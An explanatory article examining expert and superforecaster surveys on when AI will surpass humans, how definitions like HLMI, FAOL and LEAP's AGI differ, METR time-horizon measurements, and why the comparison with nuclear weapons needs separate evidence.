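# Expert forecasts of AI surpassing humans and the comparison with nuclear weapons

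## The two claims and the background they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of cognitive work. Two claims about it recur in surveys of AI researchers, open letters and the press. One is the forecast that AI will outperform humans across most or all domains, possibly within a few years. The other is the comparison with nuclear weapons, which holds that such AI will affect the world on a similar scale. Many people believe both claims and state them together, but they need different kinds of evidence.

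The forecast is about what machines will be able to do, which can in principle be tested by giving people and machines the same tasks. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about consequences, which depend on much besides ability, including who runs the systems, what those people let them do, whether anyone can stop a system that goes wrong, and how governments and rivals respond. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s with little effect on life outside chess, while a nuclear weapon can destroy a city without having any cognitive ability.

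Let A be the arrival of AI that outperforms humans by some date, and let B be an effect on the scale of nuclear weapons. The forecast is a claim about P(A), while the comparison is a claim about P(B given A), the probability of B if A happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new test results raise P(A) from 50% to 90% while P(B given A) stays at 10%. The probability that both happen rises from 5% to 9%. That is a good reason to take the matter more seriously, but it doesn't make the comparison better supported, because the test results didn't change the 10%. B could also happen without A. For example, a flawed AI component in a missile-warning system could contribute to a catastrophe while falling far short of AGI.

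Press coverage tends to merge the two claims. *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, reported that 36% of researchers in a survey thought decisions made by AI could lead to a catastrophe of that order. It also reported that 57% thought research was moving toward AGI, which Bove describes as AI able to mimic or outperform the human brain, and that 58% called AGI an important concern. The 36% figure concerns what AI decisions could cause and the 57% figure the direction of research, and readers cannot tell from the article whether the same people gave both answers. The researchers were not asked whether they expect AGI and expect it to be as bad as a nuclear war, though readers could easily conclude that a third of them do.

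The forecast also appears without the nuclear comparison. In November 2026 the defense news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline went on to report experts as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That claim is about timing, not the size of the effect. The site filed the article under "Threats", so readers saw the forecast already labeled as a danger.

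### Terms

There is no agreed line at which AI becomes AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. They point out that other definitions require more, such as actual deployment in the economy, and that the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. The distinction matters because a reason to fear AI that can outwit every human institution may not apply to AI that works about as well as a competent office employee.

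In most of the surveys that people quote on this subject, an expert is someone who has published research on AI. This is a sensible way to find people who know how the systems work, but less clearly a way to find people who know how quickly a technology spreads through an economy or what deterred governments from using nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI covers at most half of the subject when comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

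Experts make their views public mainly through surveys and signed statements. In a survey, researchers put fixed questions to a defined group and report the full range of answers, including those of people who disagree. Readers can then ask how many people received the questions and how many replied. With a signed statement, people add their names to a text they accept. In 2023, for example, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A list of signatures is good evidence that the signatories were willing to endorse those words in public, but it does not show how many people read the text and declined to sign, or how likely each signatory thought the danger was.

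A probability forecast gives a numerical chance that an event will happen by a given date. This is more precise than a phrase like "may arrive", which is compatible with a chance of 2% or of 70%. Forecasters who predict a date or a quantity often report a median, the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, along with some percentiles to show how unsure they are. For example, in January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI system would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Length was measured by the time a human engineer would need. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with one chance in five of a result below about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) and one in five of a result above about 40 hours (the 80th percentile).

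Surveys have a second kind of median, which is easy to confuse with the first. The median of a group is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If the median answer to "when will there be an even chance of AGI?" is 2045, half of those surveyed gave an earlier date, and even someone who answered 2045 may think that 2032 is quite possible.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else does or does not happen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They call this "likely" but give no probability. A system meets their definition if a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human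 team in the world with no AI. If governments or companies slowed development on purpose and 2027 passed without such a system, the forecast would not have failed.

Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They suggest that forecasters ask how the estimate would shift under different decisions. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also conditional, since it concerns what AI would do to the world once it had certain abilities. If survey respondents give only an overall probability of disaster, their answers combine how likely they think such AI is with what they think would follow.

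Some studies put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The term comes from work led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In his tournaments in the early 2010s, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world events, most of which resolved within about a year. Superforecasters usually know less about AI than the experts but more about the habits that lead to bad forecasts. It is an open question whether skill at predicting next year's elections extends to events that are decades away or unprecedented.

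### The nuclear side of the comparison

The United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the number of people killed in the two cities by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. The historian Alex Wellerstein has traced the low figure to American military estimates from the 1940s and the high one to a reassessment in the 1970s. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although the nuclear powers have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions.

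The Federation of American Scientists estimates that nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of them. Between 9,000 and 10,000 are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement.

Estimates of the death toll from an all-out nuclear war come from models. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a full-scale exchange between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly. They then modeled the smoke from burning cities, the loss of sunlight and the failure of harvests, and found that more than five billion people could starve within two years. The larger number depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere and stays there, which other scientists dispute, and on how well survivors share and replace food. A fair range is therefore hundreds of millions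 to several billion deaths.

"On the scale of nuclear weapons" could refer to the deaths that nuclear weapons have caused in war or to the deaths they might cause. The second number is more than 20,000 times the first if the five-billion estimate is right, so anyone who makes the comparison has to choose which one they mean.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Test results are evidence about the forecast, but they do not measure AI's effect on the world. The most quoted figure is the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It expresses an AI's ability as an amount of human working time.

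The method has three steps. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts took. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, several times each. Then it fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

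where b sets how steeply the agent's success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half whatever the value of b.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works. METR's explanatory page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are based on a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who is slower than someone who already knows the code.

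In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By 2026 the test was too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 already looks too low, though the change of tasks makes it hard to score strictly.

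The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong, so a reported horizon of 20 hours could really be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. Such an error is a real concern because, as Faisal notes, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. A doubling also may not represent the same progress at every task length. Using an earlier set of 228 tasks, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard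 for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and part of the early growth took less improvement in ability than it suggests. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises fairly regularly with task length, so this problem affects the recent trend less.

A bigger reservation concerns the kind of task. An automatic check can settle whether a program runs, but much professional work has no such test. METR had models design new evaluations for its own researchers to use, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even here there was movement: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations,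 where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work, among them the two that lead its index of capabilities. None met the standard it sets for employees, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Researchers disagree about how far this gap should lower expectations. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal AI use to work out the length of task that models complete there 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. Naam concludes that the well-known forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong data. The ratios are less solid than they look, because the extrapolated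 estimates come from a general capability index and some of the tasks employees give models may be impossible for anyone. Lifland and colleagues instead rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Both could be right, because a model that often fails at its assigned tasks can still speed up a laboratory a good deal if the failures are easy to spot and the successes save days.

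## What surveys count as AI surpassing humans

Survey designers have defined "AI surpassing humans" in very different ways, and wording alone can greatly affect the forecasts. In 2023, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two events that look almost identical.

### The definitions

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) uses the loosest of the well-known definitions. It reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The definition is loose because the machine can fail at many professions, only has to match a typical person at the rest, and can cost any amount.

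AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for its own surveys but gave it a stricter definition. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first survey, held in 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and noted that surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

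The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), used the same sentence but told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. It also told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their answers should not depend on whether anyone buys the machines or the law allows them.

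Other respondents to the same surveys answered a question about jobs. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when this is true of every occupation. The instructions about juries and feasibility applied here too, so FAOL requires only that someone could build machines to do these jobs, even if people still hold them.

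The most detailed definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the two criteria for AGI used in the survey's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. A commercially available AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

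The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026. Its overview, *AI and the Future of National Security*, gives the median respondent's best guess for AGI as 2032 but does not define AGI, though it defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs its work on AI security policy, says that most respondents expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years. That phrase could cover anything from a very good office assistant to HLMI, so the 2032 date may not refer to the same event as dates from other surveys.

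| Definition | How much work | Physical work | Human standard | Cost | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Not excluded | Typical human | No limit | A machine with the ability |
| HLMI | Every task | Included | "Human workers" | Below human cost | Feasible machines |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Included | "Human workers" | Below human cost | Machines that someone could build |
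| LEAP, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Up to five times human cost | A system on the market |

LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, since it excludes physical work, allows failure on one task in ten and permits a higher price. It is harder in others, since it requires a product on the market and sets the bar at the 90th percentile, where HLMI refers only to "human workers". Suppose a system on sale does an accountant's work better than nine accountants in ten, but costs four times an accountant's pay. It passes LEAP's test for that occupation but fails the HLMI and FAOL tests, and most firms would keep their accountants. Now suppose a laboratory has machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people, but keeps them for its own use. Those machines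 count as HLMI but not as LEAP's AGI, because they are not on the market.

The largest practical difference between these definitions is probably whether they include physical work. HLMI and FAOL cover jobs such as plumbing, but LEAP's definition of AGI does not, so slow progress in robotics could delay the first two by many years without delaying the third.

Some definitions have no economic criteria. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal for measuring AI rather than a survey, requires AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system could meet this definition without doing any job and however much it cost to run.

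### Why the same field answered 2047 and 2116

The 2023 survey asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 1,714 respondents) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL, 774 respondents).

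Yet a job is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every job, and FAOL has arrived as well. FAOL could even come first, since some tasks are part of no job. So for any year y, a consistent forecaster should hold that

P(FAOL by y) ≥ P(HLMI by y)

Survey respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to come much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. For FAOL, they put the chance at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

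The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups of respondents, because the survey assigned the questions at random. The gap is also not limited to one year. The 50% dates were 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for FAOL in the 2016 survey, and 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL in the 2022 survey.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. First, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". This would make HLMI look nearer if respondents expected wars or economic collapse, but it probably doesn't explain much. A straight line between the two published HLMI figures (10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047) gives about 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. If the two events are the same and the assumption explains this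 difference, respondents must have thought there was about a two-thirds chance that disruption would block an AI advance otherwise due by 2037. Few people who expected that would also give FAOL an even chance by 2116.

The second difference is that the FAOL question came after questions about specific occupations. Respondents first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too, so they had already considered a hard case when they reached the FAOL question. The largest group of their suggestions was in computer and mathematical work, which includes their own field.

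This could matter a lot because machines can do "every" job only once they can do the last one. If each of ten jobs has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are is only 35%. In reality the chances are not independent, because one advance in AI can affect many jobs, so the true figure would be higher. A respondent who reads "every task" but pictures a typical task will give too early a date. If respondents did this, the HLMI date is the more distorted of the two.

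The 2016 answers contain a similar oddity. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 45 years away, but when Grace and colleagues asked about the job of AI researcher, the median estimates ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondent had gone to university. Yet HLMI covers every task, including all of an AI researcher's. Researchers apparently give later dates when a question mentions a job, especially their own. They may feel that a job is more than its separate tasks, because someone has to choose between the tasks, combine the results and answer for mistakes. They may also be thinking about adoption, despite the instruction not to.

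In the 2023 survey, respondents also estimated how far their own subfield had come toward human-level performance since they entered it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each person's rate of progress and found that the median subfield would reach human level in 19 years. That is closer to the forecast for HLMI (24 years) than to the one for FAOL (93 years). It isn't strong support for 2047, because no particular share of subfields has to reach human level before AI does so overall.

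The 69-year gap also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. FAOL's probability climbs from 10% to 50% over 79 years, or about half a percentage point a year on average. At that rate, if respondents had been five percentage points more confident, the 50% date would have been about a decade earlier for FAOL, but only two or three years earlier for HLMI. Some respondents answered that a milestone would never happen. These answers, recorded as 100 million years, lower the average curve at every date.

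Neither 2047 nor 2116 should appear on its own as the year when AI researchers expect human-level AI. Researchers gave even odds of machines beating people at every task by 2047, but when asked when machines could do every job, they answered 2116. It is therefore wrong to cite 2047 as the forecast for every job, and misleading to cite 2116 as evidence that AGI is distant without mentioning the earlier date. Anyone who highlights one figure should at least define what it measures, say that it concerns feasibility, and mention the other date.

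### LEAP's question about a vote

No one can easily check whether a system beats nine in ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, so LEAP lets its panel decide. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists under the definition above, and the year they expected this to happen if it does. The median year among experts was 2050.

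The forecast is about the panel's opinion, which may lag behind what AI can actually do. If a system meets the criteria in 2040 but the median panelist needs four years of evidence to be convinced, the question resolves in 2044. The panel could also agree too early, for instance after impressive results in a few fields. Because the question extends to 2100, forecasters also have to guess the standards of people who may not have joined the panel yet.

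Writers can easily misreport such forecasts of a panel's vote as forecasts of the event itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this mistake in LEAP's own account of an earlier question. The question had asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid", but the report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. LEAP's team corrected the wording. If everyone is certain that 40% of the panel will vote "rapid", the expected share is 40%, but the probability that a majority votes that way is zero. The AGI question avoids confusing these two quantities by asking directly for the probability of a majority, though that is still not the probability of AGI.

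*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives two different definitions. The main text requires performance better than the 90th percentile, but a footnote to its mention of AGI timelines says that LEAP defined "this" as the first year in which an AI system on the market beats "the top human performance" on the great majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote also omits the main text's cost limit, its vote, and its condition that the system must succeed in each occupation separately, so a system could fail in a few occupations and still qualify. The post does not explain the discrepancy. The main text is the better one to quote because it sets out the criteria in full and describes the question that produced the 2050 figure.

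### A hard case: famous theorems and miscounted mugs

Current AI systems are a good test of these definitions because their abilities are so uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) opens by noting that in the autumn of 2026 AI contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Yet it also notes that some leading models cannot reliably count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture.

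The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains a question and three close variants, such as the same task with different objects. A model answers every question six times and cannot use search or run code. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

The stricter score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in a row. If it answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is

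C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third, so a single slip in 24 answers cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%. On this measure the top five models averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Errors in seeing accounted for 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

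This result shows that the models are unreliable at some things most people find easy, but not that they are worse than people at them overall. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. Human raters working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row.

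*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test, finds larger gaps in vision. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in each of three runs. Even with GPT-6 Astra included, the best score on recognizing text in images was 45%.

HLMI requires AI to do better than the human standard on every task. LEAP's AGI requires this on 90% of the tasks in each desk job, and Müller and Bostrom's version requires AI to at least match the human standard in more than half of all professions. None of these definitions depends on how far AI surpasses humans at its best task. If a system proves famous theorems but sometimes fails at simple visual tasks, the theorems are very strong evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but they bring it closer to AGI in the surveys' sense only to the extent that the same ability carries over to other work.

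The system clearly fails the HLMI and FAOL tests. One task that people do better or more cheaply is enough to fail, and a system without a robot body cannot wire a house. The 2023 respondents expected a different order of events. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and the survey's chart of milestones lists such a solution after HLMI.

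The system comes closest to meeting Müller and Bostrom's definition. A typical person miscounts things now and then, so an occasional visual error would not disqualify the system from most desk jobs. But if more than half of all professions require manual work, software alone falls short, however capable it is. The system would also fall short of the definition in *A Definition of AGI* if its eyesight is well below an adult's, because excelling in one area does not make up for a gap in versatility.

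LEAP's definition doesn't require robotics, and it allows the system to fail at one task in ten. But the 90% threshold applies within every occupation, and some desk jobs consist largely of looking at things. A model that misjudges overlapping shapes could fail at reading medical scans or checking engineering drawings while doing well at law and accounting. Today's models probably fail for more ordinary reasons, since none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met the standard for an employee.

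A later system might read scans better than 90% of radiologists on average but occasionally make a mistake that no radiologist would make. LEAP's two published criteria set no standard for reliability, so each panelist would have to decide whether the system counts as outperforming those radiologists.

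## What expert surveys have forecast

Researchers have polled computer scientists about human-level AI for more than fifty years. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. Almost none of them expected it within ten years. The rest were split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so an average would have hidden how much they disagreed.

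Later surveys asked for probabilities as well as dates. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in four groups by which year a machine that could do most human professions would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. The 170 who replied gave median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The 50% date was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 2048 among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies, while only 29 of the most-cited authors answered, so people with a special interest in AGI had a large influence on the overall date of 2040.

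### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to every researcher it could reach who had recently published at certain leading AI research venues, rather than choosing experts one by one. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is also much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's.

| Round | Publication venues | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by |
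|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 of 1,634 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 of about 4,270 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 of about 20,000 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 50% date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The four extra venues do not explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar views to those from the original two.

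The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Half of the 2023 respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% date was 17 years away, in 2040, for the first group and 34 years away, in 2057, for the second. The published figure of 2047 combines the two. Even 2057 is earlier than the combined date from the 2022 survey, so the shift between the surveys is still real. But a different wording could have moved the 2047 figure by up to a decade, which matters when comparing it with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom used the first wording, so their 2040 is best compared with the 2040 from 2023, although the later survey set a much harder test.

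Respondents revised their forecasts for HLMI far more than their forecasts for particular tasks. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, which left less room for change. But the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, and the same proportional cut to an eight-year forecast would be almost three years. The researchers seem to have changed their general expectations of AI more than their estimates of what it would do in the near term.

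Individual forecasts for HLMI ranged from a few years to many decades in both rounds. The error band around the average was narrower in 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger number of replies rather than closer agreement among respondents.

With a response rate of 15%, the people who replied may not be representative of those invited. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that, to attract more than just people with strong opinions, the survey paid participants and described its topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Some groups still replied less often. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI sooner. With equal response rates, the published date would probably have been slightly earlier.

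Grace wrote in October 2025 that AI Impacts had run a newer survey in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. The best-known forecast by AI researchers therefore dates from October 2023, before there were models trained to reason at length or agents that can work for hours. The paper about it appeared in a journal in October 2025, so citing it as a 2025 survey makes the answers look two years more recent than they are.

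### Surveys that do not ask for a date

Some large surveys since then have asked about AGI without asking when it will arrive. University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable while 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The survey was larger than the AI Impacts one, but its response rate was only 4%, according to Grace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Researchers could hold this policy view with almost any forecast.

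The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, produced the result that skeptics quote most. Its panel on the future of AI research brought together 24 researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Just over half of respondents were in North America, and about two thirds worked in academia, so people at the companies that train the largest models made up a small part of the sample.

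The AAAI figure is about whether scaling is enough, not when AGI will arrive. Someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI by 2030 if they think researchers will find what is missing. The meaning of "current approaches" is also unclear now. Companies have since put much more effort into training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which a respondent from early 2025 might count as more scaling or as a new approach. The survey does show that most of these researchers did not think larger versions of the systems they knew would be enough.

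### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry, so its results are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts. Panelists also spend longer on their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median of 44 minutes per survey for the first three waves, while the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes.

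LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed the first wave. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The median superforecaster also expected that by 2028 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

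The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security professionals from April 30 to July 15, working with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the US Department of Defense and more than a third for the State Department, and 93% had dealt with AI policy or strategy in some form. Their best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040.

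A third group answered a survey in February 2026, at a private meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing each one better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033.

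### What LEAP's numbers imply

LEAP's median of 2050 is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050. It is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 at all. To get the overall chance for a year y, the two probabilities have to be multiplied:

P(AGI by y) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by y, given AGI before 2100)

The first factor is 80%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives three values for the second.

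| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The 62.5% is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. That date is the better one to compare with the 2047 from AI Impacts, which does not assume that HLMI will ever arrive. LEAP's date is about ten years later even though its definition leaves out physical work. The two surveys asked different kinds of people, so the gap does not show that experts became more skeptical between 2023 and 2026. LEAP's date also includes any delay before most of the panel is convinced.

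These figures are approximate because they multiply medians. The 80% and the 2050 may come from different people, and the median of a set of products is not always the product of the medians. Suppose three experts give AGI an 80%, 100% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 50% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

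The shortcut is exact if ranking the experts by how likely they think AGI is gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. The two rankings are probably similar, since both answers depend on how fast an expert thinks AI is improving. An exact figure would require multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project made the largest change. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, gave such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before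 2029.

The group's earlier forecasts had moved more slowly. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, but they later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a more limited system, one that would replace an AI company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

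METR's estimate accounts for much of the jump in November. Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

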